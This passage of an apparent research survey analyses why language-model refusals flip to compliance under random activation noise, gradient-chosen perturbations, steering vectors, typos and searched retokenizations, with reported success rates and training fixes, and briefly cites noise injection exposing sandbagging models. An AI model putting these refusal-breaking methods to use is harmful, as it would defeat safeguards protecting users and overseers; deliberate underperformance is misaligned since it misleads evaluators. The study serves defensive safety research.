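Korznikov and colleagues also argue against a linear account on the grounds that the features that flipped refusals had cosines near zero with a known refusal direction. They conclude that steering does not work by opposing that direction. This conclusion is too strong, because the linear account also predicts cosines near zero. A vector 0.75 times as long as the activation needs a cosine of only about −0.026 to cover a margin of 2 percent of the activation's length. A better test would check whether successful vectors have more negative cosines, on average, than unsuccessful ones.

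The clearest evidence of nonlinearity comes from Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for sets of sparse autoencoder features whose removal ended refusals. Many features in these sets were inactive on the prompts in question, so leaving them out of the removal should have made no difference. But it cut the share of 861 harmful prompts on which the removal worked from 33 to 12 percent in Gemma and from 70 to 43 percent in Llama. Removing the active features had apparently switched on dormant ones that kept the refusal going. A model that compensates in this way would be affected less by some large disturbances than its response to small ones suggests.

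### Is the noise equal in all directions?

An experimenter who adds random vectors to activations can make sure that it is. Typos give no such control. For noise of any shape whose effect on the distance to a flat boundary follows a bell curve, the flip probability is

$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b-D}{s}\right)$$

where *b* is the average shift towards the boundary and *s* is the standard deviation of that shift. Noise with no preferred direction has *b* = 0 and *s* = *R*/√*d*.

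David and colleagues measured a 4.7-degree rotation in Llama's final activation for a typo ten tokens before the end of a message. That rotation moves the activation by about 8 percent of its length. If the movement were equally likely in all 4,096 directions, *s* would be 0.13 percent. A margin of 2 percent would be 15 standard deviations away, and a typo would almost never flip a refusal. If the movement were spread over only 100 directions, including the one that matters for refusal, *s* would be 0.8 percent and the flip probability about 0.8 percent. If typos also pushed the activation towards compliance by 1 percent on average, the flip probability would rise to about 12 percent. These numbers are illustrative, because the 2 percent margin comes from a different kind of disturbance at a different place in the model, but the direction of a typo's effect still matters much more than its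 size.

Text noise is likely to favour some directions. In a harmful request, a typo may break the word that shows the harm. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, proved the √*d* ratio for linear classifiers with a randomly chosen weight vector, but the weights of a model trained to refuse certain words are not random with respect to typos in those words. Activations also vary much more along some directions than others. Kazei found that the difference in means between refusals and wrong answers lies almost entirely in the plane where the activations vary most. If typos move activations along the same directions that separate ordinary prompts, they will disturb refusal far more than random vectors of the same length. Flip rates under typos therefore can't be converted into margins without first measuring *b* and *s* inside the model.

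### Is fragility a result of high dimension?

The geometry of noise around one prompt can also be applied to the whole distribution of inputs. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost all of the probability lies close to any set that is not extremely small, a property called concentration of measure. If a classifier's errors in such a space are not extremely rare, most inputs must be near an error.

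Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this with an artificial task. They trained networks to tell which of two spheres a point lies on, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. A gradient search nevertheless found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point, although the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. They proved that for any classifier with accuracy *p* on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

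$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

in *n* dimensions. With 99 percent accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.1. Several very different networks came close to the limit, so on this task the only way to move errors farther away is to make fewer of them.

The proof assumes that data are spread evenly over a sphere, which real data are not, as Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged. Images of handwritten digits vary mostly along a few directions, and the researchers constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 percent of the digits but was an average distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 percent, the average distance was only 1.3, so geometry did not force its errors to be that close.

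Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the assumption by showing networks the same pictures at different resolutions. As resolution rose, each class of pictures occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space, which undermines the theorems. Yet adversarial examples still became easier to find. High dimension seems to matter, but the researchers leave open whether the cause lies in the data or the networks.

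The evidence does not support applying the full account to refusal, because prompts are sequences of tokens and their activations cluster along relatively few directions, much as the digits do. If the account did hold, any appreciable rate of compliance with ordinary harmful prompts would put most refused prompts close to an accepted one, and developers could widen the margins only by making failures rarer. Only the narrower result from Ford and colleagues applies safely to refusal, because the experimenter chooses the noise and knows its distribution. If a prompt flips from refusal to compliance on 4.6 percent of tries under Gaussian noise, at least half of its noisy copies lie within 1.7σ of compliance, whatever the shape of the boundary.

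### Or of what the model has learned?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that classifiers are fragile because they learn patterns that really do predict the right label but that small changes can reverse. They define a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to an input. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change δ to each input:

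$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

with ρ and γ above zero. Non-robust features meet the first condition but not the second.

Their main experiment used small photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. A dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures classified 63.3 percent of normal photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing. In another version, all photographs from the same original class received the same wrong label, so the visible content pointed to the wrong answer. A network trained on those pictures still classified 43.7 percent of normal photographs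 correctly. The tiny alterations must have contained patterns that help classify normal photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple case, classifying data drawn from two Gaussian distributions. The best classifier gives extra weight to directions in which the data vary little, because even a small difference there is informative. A change that is small in ordinary distance can therefore have a large effect on the classifier's output. This would be a problem for any margin expressed as a fraction of the activation's length.

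Not all adversarial examples fit this account. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether altered images that fooled one network also changed the output of copies trained from different random starting points. Many of the smallest successful alterations had little effect on the copies, so they exploited quirks of one network instead of patterns in the data. When the researchers applied ordinary random changes, such as cropping and small rotations, about 86 percent of the examples designed to fool only one network returned to their original label, compared with 4.5 percent of standard adversarial examples.

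*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects to calling non-robust features "useful", because a model should also be able to learn good representations from useful features alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which would make the account less mysterious.

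This last version fits refusal well. The usual spelling of a dangerous word is a small part of a harmful request, but it strongly predicts that the model should refuse. A model that relies on this spelling will refuse correctly on most prompts, but a single typo can remove the cue while leaving the meaning clear. Random noise could then succeed without any search, because it only has to alter the right word. The account explains less about random vectors added to activations, which have no particular tendency to reverse a learned pattern.

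The theory also suggests training on altered prompts so that the model can't rely on the fragile cue alone. In Ford and colleagues' image experiments, training with random noise increased the distance to the nearest errors and made the networks tolerate more noise. Compared with training on optimized perturbations, it improved noise tolerance more but increased the distance to the nearest error less. Training on random typos might likewise protect refusals better against typos than against a deliberate search for changes that break them.

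Researchers can use the noisy prompts to test whether flips from refusal to compliance come from learned cues or from quirks of one model. If a typo works because it hides a cue that many models learn, the same altered prompt should flip other models more often than a new random alteration of that prompt does. If it works because of a quirk, the altered prompt should flip other models no more often than a new alteration does, and a second harmless typo should often bring the refusal back.

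## What happens when random noise is added to the activations?

The 2 percent margin for Llama 3.1 8B comes from an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues changed the model's activations but not its prompts. At one middle layer, they added the same random vector of fixed length to every token of the prompt and the answer, except special tokens such as the one that opens a turn. The vector's length was 0.75 times that of the average activation for Llama and 0.5 times for Qwen2.5 7B. In the February 2026 version of their paper, they tested 1,000 such vectors per model on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, using greedy decoding.

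Adding noise raised the compliance rate from 0 percent to an average of 4.6 percent for Llama and 3.8 percent for Qwen. A language model judged the answers. People checked 100 of the Llama answers it had flagged as harmful and agreed with it on 94. The judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so these rates don't include cases where the noise ended the refusal but also made the answer incoherent.

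Qwen's noise was a third shorter than Llama's, so its lower rate does not mean that its refusals are sturdier. Qwen2.5 7B uses 3,584 numbers to represent each token, and the formula that gave a margin of 2 percent for Llama gives about 1.5 percent for Qwen.

The first version of the paper, from September 2025, reported higher compliance rates of 17 percent for the older Llama 3 8B and 10 percent for Qwen2.5 7B. The noise was 2 times as long as the average activation for Llama and 1.5 times as long for Qwen, and it was added at an earlier layer. Comparing the two versions roughly tests the flat-boundary account. If Qwen's margin were 1.5 percent for every prompt, tripling the length of the noise should have raised compliance from 3.8 to about 28 percent, but it reached only 10. The change of layer and differences in margin between prompts may each explain part of the shortfall. Incoherent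 output probably explains some of it too. When Korznikov and colleagues varied the length of the noise on a single prompt, compliance did not keep rising, because very long vectors broke the model's output.

Noise had the most effect in early and middle layers and much less in late ones. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) similarly found that prompts designed to break refusals shifted activations mainly in the early and middle layers. Noise added in a late layer has few layers left to spread through, and by then the model may already have turned its decision about whether to refuse into a choice of words.

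Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with the sparse autoencoder features described earlier, many of which represent harmless concepts such as brand identity. In tests on a single prompt, these features raised compliance by only 1 to 4 percentage points more than random vectors. In some of the answers that changed from refusal to compliance, the model opened with a disclaimer and then complied. An added vector can end a refusal after the first few words because it keeps affecting the model as it writes, whereas a typo changes only the prompt.

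### How large this noise is

A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation it is added to. Adding one that is 0.75 times as long as the activation therefore rotates the activation by about 37 degrees, and adding one half as long rotates it by about 27 degrees. David and colleagues measured less than 5 degrees of rotation from a typo near the end of a message. The noise in Llama moved each activation about as far as replacing the whole prompt would, but in a direction that no ordinary prompt would produce.

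Surprisingly, the model still refused about 95 percent of the time. The 2023 GPT-2-XL experiment had already suggested that models tolerate this kind of disturbance well, since adding a random vector of the same length as a steering vector hardly changed the character of the text.

### Do the successful vectors have anything in common?

Of the 1,000 random vectors, 387 flipped at least five prompts in Llama and 313 did so in Qwen. The average flip rates mostly explain these counts. If every vector had Llama's average 4.6 percent chance of flipping each prompt, about 490 would flip five or more. At Qwen's average of 3.8 percent, about 330 would. Llama's count is lower than expected, so its flips must be concentrated on fewer vectors, some of which flip many prompts.

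That would make sense if the effective vectors shared a component. But the random vectors carried over from one category of prompt to another as poorly as the features did. Korznikov and colleagues saw only one weak pattern among the features, which was that those that flipped prompts in resistant categories were slightly better at flipping prompts in easy ones. A single shared boundary would produce a much stronger version of this pattern.

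Combining vectors gives better evidence for a shared component. Korznikov and colleagues averaged random vectors that had each flipped the same prompt. Across models, the average vector flipped other harmful prompts about four times as often as a single random vector did, though it did worse than a random vector on Qwen2.5 32B. Averaging preserves what the vectors share and shrinks the rest, so if each successful vector has a small component against refusal, that component makes up a larger part of the average. If the boundary were oriented in an unrelated direction for every prompt, an average built from one prompt would have worked no better on the others than a new random vector. The boundaries for different prompts therefore seem to be oriented partly the same way.

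### Random noise against noise chosen with gradients

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, compared random vectors with optimized ones at every layer. They disturbed the activation from which the model produces each new token, using 100 harmful prompts. Before adding a vector δ to an activation *h*, they rescaled it so that its numbers had the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as those of the activation:

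$$\delta' = \mu(h) + \frac{\delta-\mu(\delta)}{\sigma(\delta)}\,\sigma(h)$$

A vector of *d* numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ has a squared length of *d*(μ² + σ²). Noise that matches an activation's mean and standard deviation therefore has the same length as the activation. Adding a random vector of that length typically rotates the activation by about 45 degrees, though Gu and colleagues describe these shifts as minor.

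The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the noise succeeded. The first two columns of results use whichever single layer gave the highest rate. The last two count a prompt as a success if the noise worked at any layer.

| Model | Random noise, best layer | Gradient-chosen noise, best layer | Random noise, any layer | Gradient-chosen noise, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 41 | 82 | 96 | 99 |
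| Qwen2.5 7B, chat version | 45 | 74 | 89 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 69 | 64 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base version | 55 | 73 | 96 | 100 |

The any-layer figures are a poor measure of how often a single try succeeds. Llama has 32 layers, so each prompt gets 32 tries, and an average success rate of about 10 percent per layer would produce a 96 percent any-layer rate if the tries were independent. The best-layer figures are also inflated, because Gu and colleagues picked the layer after seeing the results. When they repeated the random test on Llama's chat version with three seeds, the best-layer rate was 42, 56 and 65 percent. The advantage of gradient-chosen noise could therefore range from 17 to 41 percentage points, depending on the seed.

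Their judge was also less reliable than the one Korznikov and colleagues used, agreeing with human labels on 79 percent of a sample of 100 answers. Answers in the benchmark that Gu and colleagues built from successful cases stop at 50 tokens, so some of them may start to comply but contain little of substance. Because the noise was longer, the layer favourable and the judge less accurate, the 41 percent rate does not contradict the 4.6 percent rate.

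The comparison with gradients still shows that direction matters in chat models, but it also shows the limits of treating the boundary as flat. If the boundary were flat, a vector chosen with the gradient would move the activation dozens of times as far towards it as a random vector of the same length, and should succeed almost every time at any layer where random noise succeeds for 41 percent of prompts. Vectors chosen this way succeeded for 82 percent at best, and in the base version of Llama they did slightly worse than random noise. A gradient describes the slope at the starting point, which is apparently a poor guide over a distance as long as the activation itself. Margins calculated from large noise, including the estimate of 2 percent, require similar caution because they describe an average over a wide region around the prompt, and the nearest point of the boundary could be closer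 or farther away.

### Training models to tolerate the noise

Gu and colleagues also tested a remedy they call layer-wise adversarial patch training. They took cases in which noise had flipped a refusal, added random noise at the same layer during fine-tuning, and trained the model to give its original safe answer. After only 20 training steps, they blended the new weights with the old ones, using as much of the new weights as they could without lowering accuracy on a common-sense test by more than 5 points.

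On held-out cases of the same kind, the best-layer success rate fell from 36 to 13 percent for the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B and from 60 to 28 percent for the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B. It fell only from 35 to 30 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, probably because the blend for that model contained 10 percent of the new weights, compared with 50 percent for the other two.

These results agree with Ford and colleagues' finding that training image networks on random noise made them tolerate more of it. However, Gu and colleagues checked for side effects only with tests of arithmetic and common sense, which wouldn't reveal whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests. A model trained on disturbed activations could learn to refuse whenever its activations look unusual, a shortcut like the one R2D2 learned for gibberish.

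### Does a cosine near zero rule out the refusal direction?

A random vector can cross a flat boundary with only a tiny component against refusal, as the √*d* argument shows. Steering could therefore work by opposing the refusal direction even though the cosines described earlier are near zero. Korznikov and colleagues inferred from those cosines that it does not.

The measured cosines are also hard to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues took them from the 30 most effective features, not from random vectors, and they averaged 0.027. The cosines of thirty random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would typically average within about 0.003 of zero, so the features appear to lean slightly to one side, but it is unclear which. The paper describes its refusal direction as one that bypasses safety when added, which is the reverse of the usual sign. If that description is right, the features lean towards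 compliance, by about as much as a margin of 2 percent would require. If the direction has the usual sign, they lean towards refusal, which would be hard to reconcile with the simplest linear account. The seven features whose cosines the paper lists have mixed signs and average almost exactly zero, so this evidence can't settle which way the features lean.

Even a vector with a cosine of exactly zero can weaken refusal in later layers. Let *s* be the component along the refusal direction at some later layer, and let *g* be the gradient of *s* with respect to the activation where the noise enters. For a small added vector *v*,

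$$s(x+v) \approx s(x) + g\cdot v$$

The relevant cosine is between *v* and *g*, and *g* need not point along the refusal direction. In the toy case, where the model refuses if the first number exceeds 2, suppose that a later layer subtracts the second number from the first. A prompt at (5, 1) becomes (4, 1), and the model refuses. Adding (0, 3), which is perpendicular to the refusal direction, moves the prompt to (5, 4). The later layer turns this into (1, 4), so the model no longer refuses. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of mixing between layers, as did Park and colleagues.

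Large noise could also weaken refusal without any mixing. Llama and Qwen rescale a copy of each activation to a standard size before a layer's attention and MLP components read it. Perpendicular noise makes the activation longer, so everything the activation already contained shrinks when the model rescales it. With noise of relative length *R*, the refusal component falls to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+R^2}}$$

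of what the layer would otherwise have read. That is 89 percent for the noise in Qwen, 80 percent for the noise in Llama and 71 percent for noise as long as the activation. The loss is the same for every perpendicular vector of a given length, so it can't explain why one vector flips a prompt and another does not. But it could bring every prompt closer to the point where refusal ends, and the random part of the disturbance would then decide which prompts cross. If so, the estimate of 2 percent is too low, because the formula behind it assumes that noise has no average tendency towards compliance.

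Researchers could test these explanations by adding many random vectors to the same prompt and recording the refusal component at later layers. If refusal flips because its signal weakens, the component should be lower in runs where the model complies than in runs where it refuses. If the component is just as high when the model complies, the noise must act further downstream or through another part of the model. The cosines Korznikov and colleagues report can't distinguish these cases because they measure only how closely the added vectors align with the refusal direction.

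### When steering vectors overlap with the refusal direction

Vectors with larger cosines provide a clearer test. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) studied vectors for changing a model's behaviour, such as its tendency to flatter the user. They built each vector from pairs of multiple-choice answers that differed only in whether the chosen option showed the behaviour. They measured each vector's cosine with the refusal direction, which they found using Arditi and colleagues' method. They also measured how quickly harmful compliance changed as they steered more strongly.

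On plain harmful prompts, the correlation between these two quantities was between −0.78 and −0.96 in all six models, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters. Compliance rose with vectors that pointed against refusal and fell with vectors that pointed along it. When the prompts also contained a simple attack that dictated the opening of the answer, the correlation was at least as strong as −0.92 in five of the models but disappeared in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. Each correlation comes from only about nine vectors, however. The cosines also fell into two groups, one positive and one negative, so a difference between the groups may account for much of the result.

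Li and colleagues tested whether the overlap caused the damage by removing each steering vector's component along the refusal direction before adding the vector to the model. This reduced the average change in compliance by 15 to 25 percent in most cases. Removing the component also shortens the vector, but a vector with a cosine of 0.3 with the refusal direction would lose less than 5 percent of its length, so the shortening alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

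Removing the refusal-related component left most of the damage in place, however. The cosines can predict the damage well without explaining most of it, because steering vectors that overlap with the standard refusal direction probably also overlap with other directions that affect refusal. Removing one of these directions leaves the rest. Li and colleagues suggest this explanation and add that later layers may regenerate the component they removed.

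A follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), used optimization to find a better direction to remove from the steering vector. Removing it kept refusals in place without losing the intended behaviour or causing more refusals of harmless prompts. The table gives the average percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded, across three steered behaviours and seven kinds of prompt, most of which contained an attack.

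| Model | No steering | Steering | Steering, standard refusal direction removed | Steering, learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid 45 percent of the damage in the larger Qwen model, but only about 15 percent in the other two. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it in Llama and more than all of it in both Qwen models. Removing the learned direction also worked against three kinds of attack not used in the optimization.

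Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector can be separated from the useful part. The results for Qwen suggest that their method may have offset the damage by adding a push towards refusal, whether or not it found the original cause. If the method had only removed a source of damage, compliance should have returned to its level without steering. Instead, it fell from 24.5 to 15.7 percent in the smaller model, so the edited vector was strengthening refusal. This could happen because subtracting a vector's component along some direction is the same as adding a push the opposite way, and the optimization rewarded any change that made refusal words more likely.

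Together, the two studies are good evidence that activation noise has some connection to the refusal direction. They also show that the standard direction does not fully predict how an added vector will affect refusal. A random vector has a tiny cosine with that direction, so the direction could easily account for less than half of the vector's effect.

Whether a large disturbance ends refusal also depends on its direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, a 2026 paper on steering, reports an experiment that split a steering vector for safe behaviour into parts. Subtracting the whole vector from the activations of Qwen2.5 7B raised full compliance from 2 to 56 percent. Subtracting only the part that lay in directions of high curvature left full compliance at 2 percent, although another 40 percent of the answers became partly compliant and incoherent. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting that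 part led the model to refuse every prompt. Damaging Qwen's output was therefore not enough to produce usable answers to harmful requests.

### Why does noise break refusal but not restore it?

Adding a large random vector to the activations sometimes makes a model stop refusing. In experiments that try to restore refusals, however, random controls have generally had no effect. Removing a random direction restored no refusals in Zhong and Li's persona experiment, and a random control also failed in work on retokenized prompts. One explanation is that refusal depends on a specific signal and the model complies by default, so noise can destroy the signal but is very unlikely to create it.

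Base models rarely refuse until they receive further training, which supports this view. Gu and colleagues found that large noise brought the compliance rates of chat models much closer to those of their base versions, as expected if the noise mainly disrupted what the later training had added. The any-layer rates exaggerate this similarity because they are all near 100 percent. The rescaling effect would also be one-sided, because it would weaken the strong refusal signal in a harmful prompt but change nothing in a harmless prompt, which has little refusal signal to shrink.

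Refusal may resemble deliberate underperformance on tests. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, used noise to bring out abilities that models were holding back. Both behaviors may depend on a particular signal that noise can disrupt while leaving the underlying ability more or less intact.

A more mundane explanation is that the controls were much smaller. Removing one random direction from an activation with 4,096 numbers typically changes it by about 1.6 percent of its length. The vectors that Korznikov and colleagues added to Llama were almost 50 times as large. If the boundary is flat and the margin is 2 percent, halving the length of their noise would lower the flip rate from 4.6 percent to about 0.04 percent. A control as small as removing one random direction would appear to have no effect whichever way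 the experimenter ran the test, so its failure to restore refusals is almost no evidence about whether larger noise could.

The starting prompts also differ. Korznikov and colleagues used prompts with a compliance rate of zero, so the noise could only raise it. An experiment on restoring refusals must start with prompts the model accepts, and those may lie farther from the boundary. If their margin were 4 percent instead of 2, the noise that ends 4.6 percent of Llama's refusals would cause refusals in about 0.03 percent of cases, even if the boundary were flat and the noise were equally likely to push in either direction.

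Perturbing a model doesn't always make it more compliant. When Vega and colleagues sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B, adding random strings to the end of a request made the model comply less often. Running fewer experts strengthened refusals in one of the conditions in *SafeStart*. Li and colleagues found that reversing the sign of a steering vector roughly reversed its effect on compliance with harmful requests. One of their vectors that pointed along the refusal direction also sharply increased refusals of harmless prompts. A vector with a substantial component along the refusal direction can therefore increase or decrease refusals, depending on its sign.

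The difference in size is enough to explain why the controls failed, so their failure is not evidence that compliance is the default. Base models provide better evidence for that idea. A direct test would add equally large random vectors to the activations for harmful and harmless prompts with similar margins, then count how many responses flip each way. If the boundary is flat and the noise is unbiased, the numbers should be roughly equal. If refusal needs a specific signal, far more harmful prompts should flip to compliance than harmless ones to refusal.

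Experimenters could also test each random vector twice on the same prompt, once adding it to the activations and once subtracting it. If the boundary between refusal and compliance is flat, a vector and its opposite can never both flip the same prompt from refusal to compliance, whereas noise that drowns out the refusal signal should sometimes succeed with either sign. Li and Kasneci's results for Llama 3.1 8B are tentative evidence of the second pattern. On prompts containing one type of optimized attack, their strongest steering raised harmful compliance by 29.9 percentage points in one direction and by 23.6 in the other. But these figures average over three behaviours and many prompts, so different prompts may have flipped in each direction. The rate without steering was also already close to zero, so decreases could hardly show up.

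## What does noise in the text do to the refusal signal?

Vega and colleagues suggested that scattered typos prevent more refusals than inserted strings do because typos change how the tokenizer splits the request itself. Checking this requires tracing the effect of the typos through the model. A typo turns familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, the early layers partly reconstruct the words, and the later layers must produce a refusal from that partial reconstruction.

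### How early layers rebuild broken words

In some models, the word "young" is a single token. Adding a stray "e" makes it "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg", neither of which relates to age. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* to introduce a test in which models name a word from its definition. They kept only definitions that each model answered correctly without typos, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to 86 percent for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and to 95 percent for the 27-billion-parameter version, so both models still usually gave the right word.

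In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for the layer where a model recovers a word that has been split into pieces. They took words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token, split each into two to five pieces, and compared the activation at the last piece with the model's input vectors for whole tokens. From about the eighth layer, the nearest vector was usually that of the original word. This match occurred in at least one layer for 93.2 percent of the split words, but for only 66 percent of words with a typo. A typo is evidently harder for the model to repair than a change of tokens alone, though a failed match does not prove that the meaning is lost, because the rest of the sentence may supply it.

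How well the repair works depends on where the word is split. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) compared two ways of splitting "advanced" in Llama 2 7B. When it was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted nearly the same next words as it did for the intact word. When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the final "d" as the start of a new word. They traced the repair mainly to the model's second layer, where attention carries a signal from the first piece to the last and the MLP combines it with the last piece. They also tested pairs of words that shared a last piece, where the model rebuilt one word well and the other badly. Copying the attention output from the good case into the bad one closed 53 percent of the gap between them. Attention and the MLP played the same roles in twelve models.

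Two random typos of the same size can therefore damage the refusal signal by very different amounts. This may partly explain why, in the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, a few altered copies of a prompt worked nearly every time under greedy decoding while others almost never did.

The words a model rebuilds affect its answers. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three chat models text cut into single characters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions dropped sharply when they removed the rebuilt words from the activations starting in the early layers, but changed little when they started in the later layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, only about a quarter of the words had been rebuilt early on and most of the others emerged later, yet removing the early ones caused most of the drop. Words rebuilt late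 may come too late for the model to use. If refusal works the same way, a harmful word could be readable in the model's later layers and still contribute little to the decision.

Rebuilding words does not fully explain how models cope with noisy text, though. Qwen2.5 7B recovered 51 to 55 percent of the words and lost 2 to 9 points of accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B recovered more, 56 to 71 percent, but lost more than 30 points. The models also do not seem to have components dedicated to the repair. When Tsuji and colleagues switched off the 0.5 percent of MLP neurons that responded most to typos in the smallest Gemma 2, accuracy on misspelled definitions fell from 86 to 73 percent, but accuracy on clean ones also fell, from 100 to 84 percent.

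Chat models tolerate unusual tokenizations well overall. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks with randomly chosen tokenizations. Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4 percent of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7 percent, and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1 percent.

The models also seem to treat an odd tokenization as a misspelling. Llama 3.1 8B could repeat the intended word 92 percent of the time. But when given a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word that was tokenized oddly, it picked out the misspelled one 55.8 percent of the time, little better than guessing. Retokenization can therefore stand in for typos in experiments without changing the text.

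This tolerance develops gradually during pretraining. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* tracked the activation at the last token of a prompt as OLMo 2 7B was pretrained. The shifts caused by retokenization and typos shrank in every layer examined except the final one, where they grew. That layer is separated from the one before it only by a rescaling step, so the growth may reflect the scale of the activations more than any loss of tolerance.

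### From recognizing harm to refusing

A model that has rebuilt the words of a harmful request still has to turn them into a refusal. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, studied this step in 18 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and its chat version. For the output of every attention and MLP component, they asked how well a probe could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and how much the output pushed the model towards refusing. They measured the push as a change in the score

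$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r\in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c\in C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

Here $z(h)$ stands for the logits the model would produce if $h$ were its final-layer activation, $R$ is a set of tokens typical of refusals, and $C$ is a set of tokens typical of compliance. The score resembles the log-odds Arditi and colleagues used, but it can be computed at every layer.

Harmfulness was easiest to read from the attention outputs, especially in the early layers, and it was already readable in the base models. The push towards refusal came mostly from the MLPs, and in the chat models mostly from the late MLPs. The last quarter of the layers supplied 23 percent of the MLPs' positive contributions in the median base model and 64 percent in the median chat model. Chat training strengthened the MLPs' push in all 18 pairs of base and chat models, but it did not consistently make harmfulness easier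 to read.

The score may exaggerate the role of the late layers, because it is calculated as if the model were about to turn every activation into a word, and late activations are closer to that point. Arditi and colleagues could also control refusal with directions from earlier layers. But Weng and colleagues have causal evidence that the two stages are linked. Altering attention in earlier layers changed the final refusal score, and resetting the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that change.

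Noise in a prompt could disrupt either the model's harmfulness signal or its refusal signal. Weng and colleagues did not test typos, but they found that some prompts designed to break refusals weakened both signals, while others weakened the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal readable.

### Changing the tokens but not the text

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, measured what happens to refusal when only the tokens change. They first tested the base version of OLMo 2 7B on 20 ordinary sentences. They tried every way of splitting one token in two, 526 splits in all, and recorded how the probability of a fixed continuation changed. The median split made the continuation about 10 percent less likely, and 39 percent of the splits made it more likely. The largest drop, by a factor of about 56, came from splitting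 "river" into "riv" and "er".

Over up to 20 successive token splits, a rise common to all sentences accounted for 36 percent of the variation in the effect, differences between sentences for 43 percent, and the choice of which tokens to split for only 21 percent. Hughes and colleagues found something similar for refusals, where the prompts differed much more consistently than the successful noise did.

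To study refusal itself, Wolf and colleagues used the chat version of the model. They trained one probe to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and another to sort harmful prompts into six topics, such as fraud or malware. Both probes were trained on the activation at the last token before the answer, using only normally tokenized prompts. The researchers then applied the probes, unchanged, to 63 held-out harmful prompts, each retokenized in two ways. One version was split at random, and the other came from a search for splits that make the model comply. Both versions of a prompt had the same number of tokens. The table gives the share of the 63 prompts that each probe classified correctly, with the number in brackets.

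| Tokenization | Refusal probe | Topic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.000 (63) | 0.762 (48) |
| Random | 0.603 (38) | 0.571 (36) |
| Searched | 0.317 (20) | 0.587 (37) |

Always guessing the most common topic would score 0.35. With the splits found by the search, the refusal probe missed 18 more prompts than it did with random retokenization, while the topic probe missed no more. These splits evidently suppress the refusal signal but leave the topic of the request as readable as random splits do.

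Random retokenization was less selective than the search. The refusal probe lost 25 of its 63 correct classifications, and the topic probe lost 12 of its 48, nearly half of its advantage over guessing. The two losses are hard to compare because the refusal probe chooses between two labels and the topic probe among six. The clearest evidence that refusal can fail while the model still understands the prompt comes from the search, so it applies only partly to random noise.

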